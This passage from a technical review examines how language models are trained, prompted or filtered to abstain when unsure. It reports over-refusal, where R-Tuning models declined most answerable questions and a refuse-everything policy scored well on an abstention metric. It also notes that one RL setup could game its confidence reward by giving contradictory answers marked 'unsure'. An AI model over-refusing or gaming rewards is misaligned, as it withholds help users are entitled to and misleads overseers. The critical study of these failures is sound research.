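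In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues calculated the average difference between Gemma 3 27B's activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all answered correctly. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. Accuracy among the answers given fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the intervention mainly changed how often the model answered.

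This is causal evidence that something in these activations controls abstention, but it may not be only confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the resulting direction includes the tendency to abstain. In their statistical analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measure that shift by the same gap. Since the model picks its most probable option, measuring a change in the gap is close to measuring the decision itself.

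In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to abstain below a stated confidence threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, but GPT-4o did not apply them literally. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. An operator who sets a threshold in a prompt would have to test its effect on each model.

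Kumaran and colleagues found the same link between confidence and abstention in all four models they analysed. They excluded a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, although it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than option probability did. A model's abstentions can therefore follow a signal that predicts correctness less well than the option probability available to a filter.

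None of the four phases compares a model before and after fine-tuning. The results suggest that if training raises a model's internal confidence, the model will abstain less, whether or not it has become more accurate. They also give little support to the idea that a model's activations contain much more information about its mistakes than its output does. In Gemma, a linear probe on the activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of .59, compared with .62 for the confidence score from its output. Without the same measurement on the base model, we cannot tell whether training removed a better signal or there never was one.

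## Experiments that train confidence or abstention

Researchers have also trained confidence directly, instead of measuring how other training affects it. Some teach a model to report how likely its answer is to be right, as Xie and colleagues did with self-evaluation examples. Others teach it to say "I don't know" to questions it would get wrong. Another option is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate component to choose which of its answers to release.

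With a reported confidence or a separate score, an operator can choose any threshold and change it after training. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" instead uses a threshold set during training, and it usually does not show the answer it would have given.

### Learning from graded answers

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to judge whether their own answers were right. They used Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. The training data contained about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, and each question came with the model's answer and a grade of right or wrong. They trained each model to predict the grade from the question and the answer.

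They compared three classifiers. The first was a probe on the final layer of the frozen model. The second added LoRA adapters, which could change the activations that the probe read. The third also used LoRA, but trained the model to reply with a yes or no token when prompted about whether the answer was correct. With LoRA, the loss also penalised predictions that moved far from the base model's. On average over the six models, this penalty cut ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%, so it mainly corrected how high the scores were rather than how they ranked the answers.

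The evaluation used MMLU, both with its answer options and in an open version without them. Even the frozen probe did better than scores that need no training when the options were given, but good results on the open version required both LoRA and the question in words. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and adding more than about 5,000 helped little.

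The scores were about as good in social science as in other subjects, even though the training data contained almost no social science. Classifiers trained on either multiple-choice or open questions often beat the untrained yes-or-no score on the other format, though moving from multiple choice to open questions was harder than the reverse.

Kapoor and colleagues tested what the classifier had learned. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so only the question could help predict the grade. A classifier trained on this data did about as well as the frozen probe but clearly worse than the one trained on the real answers. The trained score therefore seems to combine recognising difficult questions with judging the answer itself. It does not seem to depend on private self-knowledge, because Mistral 7B ranked Llama 2 7B's answers better than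 Llama 2 7B did.

In this design, the original weights produce the answer and the adapted weights evaluate it. Training therefore cannot change the model's answers, and the adapted model is in effect a separate filter.

### Learning from agreement between samples

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. They sampled ten answers to each training question and used the most common one as the target answer, whether or not it was right. The target confidence was the observed accuracy of answers with the same level of agreement, plus random noise of up to 0.05. On MMLU-Pro, for example, agreement of 8 in 10 might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%, which gives a target of about 0.35. They used the usual cross-entropy loss on the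 target text.

They also trained the model on a comparative task, in which it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The target is the question whose sampled answers agree more. Because the model doesn't have to give a number, the task tests discrimination without any effect from how the model uses a confidence scale.

The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. The tests outside these domains used TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA (medical questions) and LegalBench (legal questions). The table shows the quality of GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence after training on all three domains.

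| Test set | AUROC: before | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare | Trained on both | ECE: before | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | .52 | .67 | – | – | .61 | .04 | – | – |
| GSM8K | .53 | .77 | – | – | .75 | .06 | – | – |
| TriviaQA | .75 | .86 | – | – | .42 | .08 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | .67 | .73 | .63 | .76 | .10 | .18 | .13 | .13 |
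| MetaMedQA | .71 | .75 | .69 | .79 | .23 | .18 | .27 | .15 |
| LegalBench | .58 | .63 | .58 | .66 | .33 | .20 | .27 | .15 |

Training on stated confidence raised AUROC on all six sets, although the gain on LegalBench was not significant. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains came from ranking answers better by confidence. In use, the trained model needs only one call instead of the ten samples.

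The large calibration gains within the training domains call for more caution, because Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions with perfect agreement from both the training and test sets. The remaining questions were unusually hard, so a confident model looks very overconfident on them. Because the untrained model was overconfident, its ECE of .75 on GSM8K means that it got at most about a quarter of the test questions right. A model that learns its confidence levels on such a mixture may be underconfident on ordinary questions. This could explain why ECE rose from .10 to .18 on TruthfulQA, where the researchers kept all the questions.

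Training on comparisons did not improve stated confidence, and Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn the two tasks as separate routines. It is less clear whether training on stated confidence alone improves comparisons. After this training, when the model compared pairs of MetaMedQA questions with one right and one wrong answer, it picked the one with the right answer 74% of the time instead of 66%, a significant gain. On TruthfulQA, this share fell from 47% to 44%.

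Training on both tasks gave the best AUROC for stated confidence in all three new domains, though the extra training examples may account for part of the gain. Llama showed the same pattern. The average AUROC of its stated confidence in the new domains was .74 after training on both tasks and .70 after training on stated confidence alone, but its comparisons did not improve.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

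R-Tuning, a 2024 method, teaches a model to abstain through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. As An and Xu (2025) describe it in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, the model first answers every training question. It is then trained with cross-entropy loss to give the reference answer to the questions it got right and "I don't know" to those it got wrong. Variants use the entropy of several sampled answers, instead of correctness, to decide which questions get which target response.

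The original version of R-Tuning trains a model to answer or decline a question according to whether a single attempt was correct. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model answers many questions correctly with some prompts and wrongly with others, so the training target for such a question can depend on chance.

An and Xu's method, FiSCoRe, uses reinforcement learning and rewards each answer separately. The model writes an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as abstention. For each training question, the method samples ten answers and groups them by meaning. An answer marked "sure" earns the confidence reward if at least five of the ten answers share its meaning, and one marked "unsure" earns it if fewer do. The correct label can therefore differ between answers to the same question.

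The model is also rewarded for correct formatting and correct answers. The correct-answer reward has four times the weight of the confidence reward. Without it, the model abstained on almost every question. It could collect the full confidence reward by producing answers that disagreed with one another and marking each one "unsure".

*SelectLLM* (Mao, Durand and colleagues, 2026) builds selective prediction into fine-tuning and optimises the model's performance on the questions it answers. An objective that counted only mistakes on answered questions would be lowest when the model answered almost none, so the method aims to balance coverage and usefulness. Mao and colleagues report better abstention than standard baselines, with high accuracy, on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and a set of medical questions.

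### How refusing too much can raise a score

An and Xu judge abstention by comparing the trained model with the initial one. They call a question "known" if the initial model answered it correctly and "unknown" otherwise.

| | Trained model answers correctly | Trained model answers wrongly | Trained model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known question | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| Unknown question | – | N₄ | N₅ |

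N₃ counts over-refusals, where the model declines a question it could have answered. Applied to unknown questions, the F1 score for refusals that Shi and colleagues used becomes

$$F1_{\text{abs}}=\frac{2N_5}{N_3+N_4+2N_5}.$$

A model that refuses every question scores well when it doesn't know the answers to most of them. Qwen 2.5 7B initially answered 27.6% of the Natural Questions test correctly. If it refused every question, it would have N₃ = 27.6, N₄ = 0 and N₅ = 72.4 for every 100 questions. Its score would be 144.8/172.4, or 84.0%, which is 0.5 percentage points below R-Tuning's 84.5%.

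The table shows this comparison for all of An and Xu's test sets. The training questions came from Pararel, a collection of simple facts, so the other three sets are out of domain. SciQ contains school science questions. The score for refusing everything can be calculated from the initial accuracy. All values are percentages.

| Model and test set | Accuracy: initial | R-Tuning | FiSCoRe | Abstention F1: refuse everything | R-Tuning | FiSCoRe |
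|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Pararel | 48.8 | 40.5 | 59.4 | 67.7 | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 68.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 37.1 | 10.8 | 21.7 | 77.2 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 65.3 | 14.6 | 52.4 | 51.5 | 51.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Pararel | 44.1 | 31.8 | 51.9 | 71.7 | 86.4 | 72.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 51.7 | 15.1 | 51.3 | 65.1 | 71.0 | 79.1 |
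| Qwen 2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 27.6 | 4.5 | 20.4 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SciQ | 68.8 | 19.9 | 58.0 | 47.6 | 53.9 | 54.5 |

On Pararel, R-Tuning did much better than refusing every question and kept most of the model's right answers. On the other datasets, its abstention score was at most 6.3 points above that of a model that never answers, and it lost most of the right answers. After training, Llama lost its right answers to at least 42% of all TriviaQA questions.

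An and Xu therefore take the harmonic mean of this score and a matching F1 score for answering, so a model that refuses everything gets zero. By this measure, R-Tuning beat FiSCoRe on Pararel for both models (79.0 to 74.3 for Llama and 82.7 to 76.6 for Qwen). Outside the training domain, FiSCoRe scored higher in all six cases, for example 70.8 to 49.5 for Llama on TriviaQA.

Prompting without training also did better than R-Tuning out of domain. In each of the six cases, at least one of two prompts that let the model say "I don't know" or "I am unsure" had a higher combined score. Supervised training on one narrow set of questions can therefore lead to worse abstention on other questions than a simple instruction does.

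These scores cannot be converted exactly into coverage and selective risk. The table of outcomes has no category for unknown questions that the trained model answers correctly. FiSCoRe raised Llama's accuracy on Pararel from 48.8% to 59.4%, so the trained model must have answered some of these questions correctly. Part of FiSCoRe's advantage may therefore come from new knowledge or better answers rather than better abstention.

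The Reliability Score errs in the opposite direction. It multiplies the share of questions answered by the share without a wrong answer, then adds the share of abstentions multiplied by accuracy. An and Xu show that a model that knows none of the answers scores 0 if it declines every question, but 0.25 if it guesses wrongly on half of them. Reporting coverage and selective risk together avoids both problems.

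### A separate selector on TriviaQA and NQ-Open

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026) gives both figures for all its methods. It compares reinforcement learning with two ways of filtering the answers of an unchanged Qwen3-14B. For a threshold τ, a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ, and abstention scores 0. This is the scoring rule from the first section multiplied by 1 − τ, so answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right exceeds τ.

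The filter asks the original model whether its answer is true and takes z, the difference between its raw scores for "True" and "False". It turns z into a probability,

$$\hat p=\sigma(\alpha z+\beta),$$

with α and β fitted on 500 TriviaQA questions. The selector asks the same question but uses a LoRA adapter trained with binary cross-entropy on 8,000 graded answers, four for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. It then gets the same kind of calibration. Both methods judge identical answers and release those with a probability above τ.

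In the reinforcement learning runs, the model itself learned whether to answer or write "IDK", with the scoring rule as its reward. It trained on 504 TriviaQA questions with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The tests used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in this training. The researchers trained every version with three random seeds.

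The table gives results over both test thresholds. It includes two of the four reinforcement learning variants, one in which the penalty followed the requested threshold and one in which it stayed at 0.75.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Selective risk | Average score | NQ-Open: coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −.279 |
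| Reinforcement learning, varying penalty | 27.6% | 22.1% | +.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −.023 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −.077 |
| Filter without calibration | 71.0% | 35.7% | −.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −.229 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −.012 |

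On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and got fewer of them wrong. Its average score was higher with all three seeds, and the 99% interval for the gain was .010 to .026, though the averages combine two quite different results.

| Test set and threshold | Filter: coverage | Filter: selective risk | Selector: coverage | Selector: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
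| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

At a threshold of 0.65, the two methods covered nearly the same share of TriviaQA, and the selector cut the risk from 23.0% to 16.2%. Nearly all the gain in coverage came at 0.85, where the filter released only two answers because its calibrated probabilities almost never reached that threshold. The comparison at 0.65 therefore best shows how much the selector improved the choice of answers.

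The improvement came from a better ranking. AUROC rose from .779 with the original score to .852 with the selector. As a control, the researchers used the selector's 8,000 grades only to rescale the original score, which left the ranking unchanged and gave no gain over the filter. The grades helped only when the adapter could learn new features of the question and the answer.

The better ranking carried over to NQ-Open, where AUROC rose from .648 to .787, but the calibration did not. At a threshold of 0.65, a well-calibrated selector should be wrong on less than 35% of its answers, but this one was wrong on 45.7%. At 0.85, it was wrong on 33.8% instead of less than 15%. Its average score on NQ-Open was still below zero, so a system that never answered would have scored higher.

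A stricter threshold for NQ-Open might not have helped much. On a smaller set of 200 NQ-Open questions, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 lowered the selector's risk from 41.3% to 34.9%, but coverage fell from 15.3% to 10.5%. Even at the higher threshold, an operator who tolerated mistakes in 35% of answers would do barely better than by abstaining on every question.

Some of these mistakes were grading errors, because the automatic grader required an exact match with a reference answer. A person working with ChatGPT's suggestions reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct answers that the grader had marked wrong, 19 of them on NQ-Open. Correcting these grades raised the selector's average score on NQ-Open from −.012 to −.004 and left its advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged. The remaining answers still have their automatic grades, so the true result on NQ-Open is uncertain.

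### Why reinforcement learning hardly responded to the threshold

The threshold in the prompt had little effect on the trained models. When it rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage of TriviaQA fell by only 2.0 percentage points for the model trained with a varying penalty and 2.2 points for the one trained with a fixed penalty. The selector's coverage fell from 41% to 21%.

Part of the reason lies in how this kind of training computes its updates. For each question, the model samples eight responses. The update for a response depends on its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

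$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j .$$

Suppose all eight responses are answers, and three are right. A right answer has a reward of 1 − τ, and the other seven responses have an average reward of 2/7 − τ. Its advantage is the difference, 5/7, which does not depend on τ. The threshold τ affects the update directly only when some of the eight responses are abstentions. A model that seldom abstains at the start of training therefore gets little training signal about when to abstain.

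The results also varied between seeds. The varying penalty gave a better average score on TriviaQA than the fixed penalty with two seeds and a worse score with the third, and the 99% interval for the difference included zero. The choice of reward had a clearer effect in an earlier round of experiments. A reward that penalised mistakes gave Qwen3-14B an average TriviaQA score .167 higher than a reward for right answers alone, though the model still did not beat the calibrated filter.

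For an operator with limited compute, the selector was faster and more reliable than reinforcement learning. The three selector runs took 1.9 hours and the twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours, not counting 1.8 hours to prepare the shared candidate answers. The comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is worse at teaching abstention in general, because the selector learned from 2,000 questions, while the reinforcement learning runs were limited to 504 to save compute.

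### Rewarding abstention in the prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve abstention without training. They prompted the model to state its confidence, told it the payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know"), and gave it five principles about truthfulness and responsibility. When the model abstained, they used a second prompt to make it give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right or a wrong answer.

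The main test was PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. Each cell gives coverage followed by selective risk.

| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% / 53.3% | 99.9% / 44.4% | 96.3% / 68.3% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0% / 22.0% | 70.4% / 32.5% | 0.2% / 12.1% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% / 32.3% | 70.6% / 33.0% | 44.7% / 57.1% |
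| I-CALM | 56.4% / 35.5% | 70.6% / 32.2% | 44.7% / 51.5% |

I-CALM cut GPT-5 mini's error rate on the questions it answered from 53.3% to 35.5%, but coverage fell from 97% to 56.4%. A simple threshold on stated confidence did slightly better at the same coverage, with an error rate of 32.3%. I-CALM did slightly better than the threshold for Gemini and clearly better for Llama.

Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% over the threshold. Their measure is the share of wrong answers the model withholds minus the share of right answers it withholds. The result was 8% worse for GPT-5 mini, 16% better for Gemini and 78% better for Llama, so most of the average improvement comes from Llama, the weakest model.

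The payoffs influenced the models, but GPT-5 mini also answered when they favored abstaining. Under these payoffs, answering is better than abstaining only if the probability of being right is above 0.7. GPT-5 mini's answers were right 64.5% of the time, so they earned 0.29 points each on average, less than the 0.4 for abstaining. Across all questions it averaged 0.34 points, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by never answering. Its results when it was simply allowed to say "I don't know" would have earned 0.45 under the same payoffs.

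More extreme payoffs confirm this. Raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 to 100 should make the model answer only when it is more than 99.4% sure, but the error rate among its answers hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. Setting the reward for abstaining to 40, more than any answer could earn, lowered the error rate to 28.5%, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

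Removing parts of the prompt also changed how often GPT-5 mini abstained. Coverage was 76% and risk 43% without the payoffs, 68% and 42% without the principles, and 25% and 26% without the request for confidence. Zong and colleagues found that all the versions they tested lay close to a single curve of risk against abstention. So for this model, the prompt seems mainly to select a point on an existing trade-off, as a threshold does, but with less control over which point.

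### Training the model or adding a filter

Training the answering model has practical advantages. A model that states its confidence reliably needs only one call, and users can read the result without access to token probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues achieved this with almost no change in accuracy, and the ranking of answers by confidence also improved in domains outside the training data. A model that says "I don't know" directly can skip writing an answer. Training can also turn wrong answers into right ones, which no filter can do, as FiSCoRe did on Pararel.

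The main risk is a lasting change in the model's behaviour. After R-Tuning, the models declined most of the questions outside the training domain that they could have answered, and an operator cannot undo this by lowering a threshold. FiSCoRe lost far fewer right answers and still writes an answer when it is unsure. But this makes it take three to four times as long as ordinary answering in An and Xu's tests, so it loses part of its speed advantage over a filter.

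A separate filter leaves the original model's answers and accuracy unchanged, and it lets the operator choose the coverage after training. On a panel of 200 TriviaQA questions, raising the selector's threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 cut coverage from 45.7% to 1.3% and risk from 16.1% to 0%. For the model trained by reinforcement learning with a varying penalty, coverage fell only from 29.8% to 24.5% and risk from 26.8% to 24.5%. One filter may also work for several models, since Kapoor and colleagues' classifiers could judge another model's answers.

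However, a filter adds a scoring step to every question and usually needs graded answers. It can also become outdated if later fine-tuning changes which mistakes the model makes. Its probabilities may be wrong on new kinds of questions, as they were on NQ-Open, but models trained to state their confidence have the same problem. In both designs, the ranking of the scores transferred better than their absolute values, so an operator needs some graded answers from the new domain to choose the threshold.

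The evidence favours a separate selector for selective answering when the threshold may change. There is good evidence on TriviaQA that a selector outperforms a calibrated filter, though only for one model. It is less certain that a selector outperforms training the model itself, because no experiment here compares a selector with a method like FiSCoRe on the same answers, at the same coverage and with the same amount of training data.

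## Evidence from systems in use

A confidence threshold suits only the model and questions it was chosen for. Further training can change the model's confidence scores, its answers or both, and users may start asking different kinds of questions. Most evidence on these problems comes from benchmarks, but Capital One, an American bank, has published results for a filter it uses in production.

### How retraining makes a threshold stale

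Suppose retraining leaves the ten example answers unchanged but replaces each confidence c with 0.5 + c/2. AUROC stays at 0.79, but all ten answers now pass the old threshold of .55, and the risk rises from 17% to 40%. Raising the threshold to .775, which is 0.5 + .55/2, selects the original six answers again.

The table compares this with two other changes. In one, retraining halves every score. In the other, the right answer at .95 and the wrong answer at .50 swap scores.

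| Effect of retraining | AUROC | Coverage at .55 | Risk at .55 | Threshold that restores the old result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 60% | 17% | .55 |
| c becomes 0.5 + c/2 | 0.79 | 100% | 40% | .775 |
| c becomes c/2 | 0.79 | 0% | no answers | .275 |
| Two answers exchange scores | 0.54 | 60% | 33% | none |

After the exchange, the most confident answer is wrong, so any threshold that releases an answer also releases this wrong answer. The lowest risk any threshold can reach is 25%. To reduce it further, the operator needs a better confidence score or more accurate answers.

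An operator can measure coverage without grading any answers, and a jump from 60% to 100% is a clear warning. Coverage does not reveal the exchange, because it stays at 60% while the risk doubles. Resetting the threshold to restore the old coverage is risky for the same reason. This method finds the right threshold when only the level of the scores has changed, but it cannot detect a change in their order.

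Fine-tuning can shift the level of confidence scores by a large amount. In the retrieval test with Qwen3-4B, a threshold of 0.1 triggered retrieval for 25% of questions before supervised fine-tuning and 1.6% after.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The error rate on a set of graded answers can be low by luck, so a threshold that just meets a target there may miss it in use. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for this with a confidence interval. The operator chooses the highest acceptable selective risk, α, and the acceptable probability, δ, of ending up with a threshold whose true risk is higher. The procedure then has four steps:

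1. The finished model answers a set of questions like those that users will ask. The system computes a score for each answer, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong.
2. The operator fixes a list of K candidate thresholds without looking at the grades.
3. For each candidate, the operator counts the n answers that pass and the k mistakes among them, then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate.
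4. Among the candidates with a bound no higher than α, the operator picks the one that releases the most answers. If no candidate qualifies, the available data cannot support the target.

Dong and Shinnou give two versions of the bound. The Hoeffding bound adds a margin that depends only on the number of answers:

$$B_{\mathrm H}=\frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The Clopper-Pearson bound is the error rate p at which k or fewer mistakes in n answers would have a probability of only δ/K:

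$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=\frac{\delta}{K}.$$

The division by K is there because each additional candidate has another chance to pass by luck.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 graded answers and five candidate thresholds, with α = 10% and δ = 5%.

| Answers that pass | Wrong | Observed error rate | Clopper-Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 13.7% |
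| 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| 600 | 42 | 7.0% | 9.8% | 13.2% |
| 800 | 72 | 9.0% | 11.6% | 14.4% |
| 1,000 | 130 | 13.0% | 15.7% | 17.8% |

With the Clopper-Pearson bound, the operator picks the threshold that releases 600 answers. The threshold that releases 800 also had an observed error rate below 10%, but its true rate could plausibly be above 10%. The Hoeffding bound certifies none of the candidates, because it does not account for low error rates varying less from sample to sample. Certifying a risk of 5% with a single candidate and no observed mistakes takes 59 answers with the Clopper-Pearson bound and 600 with the Hoeffding bound.

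The resulting guarantee applies to the error rate among the answers that users receive. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because the method uses them only to rank the answers. A poor ranking doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it leaves the operator with low coverage or no usable threshold.

Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven instruction-tuned models, with semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. For each run, they split the questions at random, using half to choose the threshold and half to test it. The table shows averages over 100 runs on TriviaQA with the Clopper-Pearson bound. They found a threshold for the 10% target in every run.

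| Model | Error rate without a filter | 5% target: runs with a threshold | Coverage | Risk | 10% target: coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16.3% | 66 | 23.8% | 3.8% | 51.7% | 8.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 1 | 29.9% | 5.7% | 56.7% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 100 | 71.6% | 4.2% | 93.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8.8% | 100 | 62.1% | 4.0% | 99.9% | 8.8% |

Qwen 2.5 14B made fewer mistakes than Llama 3.1 8B, but it could answer fewer questions at the 5% target. Its semantic entropy apparently ranked its answers less well.

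Vicuna 7B missed the 5% target in the only run that found a threshold. On CommonsenseQA, 14 runs with Vicuna 13B found a threshold, and their average risk was 5.5%. When a target is barely attainable, the runs that find a threshold tend to be those with a lucky set of graded answers. This is consistent with the theorem, which counts a run without a threshold as a success, but an operator should be wary of a threshold that only just passes.

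The experiments also depart from the procedure that the proof covers. They use every observed score as a candidate and don't divide δ by K. Dong and Shinnou justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which tests candidates in a preset order at the full δ. This method must stop at the first failure, but their published algorithm goes through all the scores and keeps the largest that passes. Dong and Shinnou also report average error rates, although the theorem limits how often a run's error rate exceeds the target.

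The guarantee, such as a 5% limit on errors, covers only what the grader counts as an error. For TriviaQA, an answer counted as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6. Under this rule, Vicuna 7B answered 83% of the questions correctly, while Xie and colleagues measured 54% for the much newer Qwen3-4B. The set-ups differ, but the gap suggests that the 0.6 rule is lenient.

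The proof also assumes that the graded answers and the future ones come from the same distribution, and that the model and its sampling method stay fixed. Fine-tuning breaks these assumptions, and a new prompt or new retrieval documents can too. The operator then has to generate and grade new answers, but can reuse the old questions if they were not in the fine-tuning data. If the model has trained on them, it will probably be more accurate on them than on users' questions, and the bound will be too low.

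### Questions of a new kind

A guaranteed limit on the error rate can fail even if the model and threshold stay the same. Suppose the limit is 10%, and 900 of every 1,000 released answers concern familiar topics and have an error rate of 5%, while the other 100 concern unfamiliar topics and have an error rate of 55%. That makes 100 mistakes, which just meets the limit. If the share of unfamiliar topics then doubles, the overall error rate rises to 15%. The guarantee limits only the average, so even before the change it allowed more than half of the answers on unfamiliar topics to be wrong.

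Kamath and colleagues studied abstention on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, to their knowledge the first such study in language processing. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD for two epochs. It answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of the questions in five other collections. At a confidence of 0.6, about 80% of its SQuAD answers were right, compared with about 45% of its answers to the other questions. A confidence threshold chosen on SQuAD alone would therefore let through far too many wrong answers when other questions were mixed in.

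Selective answering got worse because the test mixed SQuAD questions with questions from other collections. On this mixture, the separate classifier raised coverage from 48% to 56%. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from outside it, the model's own probabilities did about as well as the classifier. The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it used only seven inputs: passage length, answer length and the five highest answer probabilities. Without passage length, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passage lengths differ greatly between the collections, so the classifier could use them as a clue to where a question came from.

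The classifier had to be trained on some unfamiliar questions, but these did not have to be the same kind as those in the test. Coverage was 53.7% when Kamath and colleagues trained the classifier on SQuAD alone, and 51.8% when they used no classifier and instead added the unfamiliar questions to the answering model's training data. When the extra questions came from the same collection as the unfamiliar half of the test, fine-tuning the answering model on them gave a lower average risk than using the classifier. An operator who can collect examples of the new questions may therefore do better to retrain the model on them and then choose a new threshold.

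A score that predicts wrong answers may not identify questions that have no answer. When Kamath and colleagues tried their method on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, the classifier reached only 54.0% accuracy, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common response. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) therefore uses two thresholds, one for confidence in the answer and one for an answerability score. The answerability score alone could not keep the rate of wrong answers low. The upper bound on that rate was between 0.31 and 0.47 even for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

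*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* chooses both thresholds on one set of questions and checks them on another, where it computes a Clopper-Pearson bound for each of the two error rates. The bounds need no correction for the number of candidate thresholds, because the thresholds are fixed before the check. Each bound has at most a 5% chance of failing, so both hold with a probability of at least 90%. They do not cover kinds of questions that are missing from both sets.

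### A filter in customer support

Huang and colleagues built their filter at Capital One for support agents who look up procedures in about 8,500 internal documents. The system retrieves relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. The filter then runs the question, passages and answer through Llama 3.1 8B and collects the activations for the answer's tokens. A small network processes these activations in order and estimates the probability that the answer is right. If the estimate is below the threshold, the agent does not see the answer.

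To build the training data, the researchers sampled answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from agents across products and lines of business. Experts then checked whether each answer was correct, complete and supported by the passages. The filter's AUROC was .772, compared with .663 for a score based on token probabilities and .590 for a hallucination detector from Vectara. Fine-tuning that detector raised its AUROC to .634.

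Huang and colleagues highlight a threshold of 0.5, at which 95% of the displayed answers were correct and the filter withheld 29.9% of all answers. The table converts their published, rounded percentages into approximate counts per 1,000 answers.

| Threshold | Right, shown | Wrong, shown | Right, withheld | Wrong, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 805 | 51 | 95 | 49 |
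| 0.5 | 666 | 35 | 234 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 466 | 14 | 434 | 86 |

At a threshold of 0.5, nearly four in five of the withheld answers were right. A threshold of 0.1 removed about half of the mistakes and withheld about two right answers for each wrong one. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 withheld roughly nine more right answers for each additional mistake removed. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, which may be true in banking but not in every product.

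Huang and colleagues rejected methods based on repeated sampling because these would be too slow and expensive for a service that handles thousands of queries a day. Their filter took an average of 221 milliseconds with activations from the last layer and 139 milliseconds with those from the 16th. It was also slightly more precise with the 16th layer: 97% of the displayed answers were correct, with 31.3% of all answers withheld.

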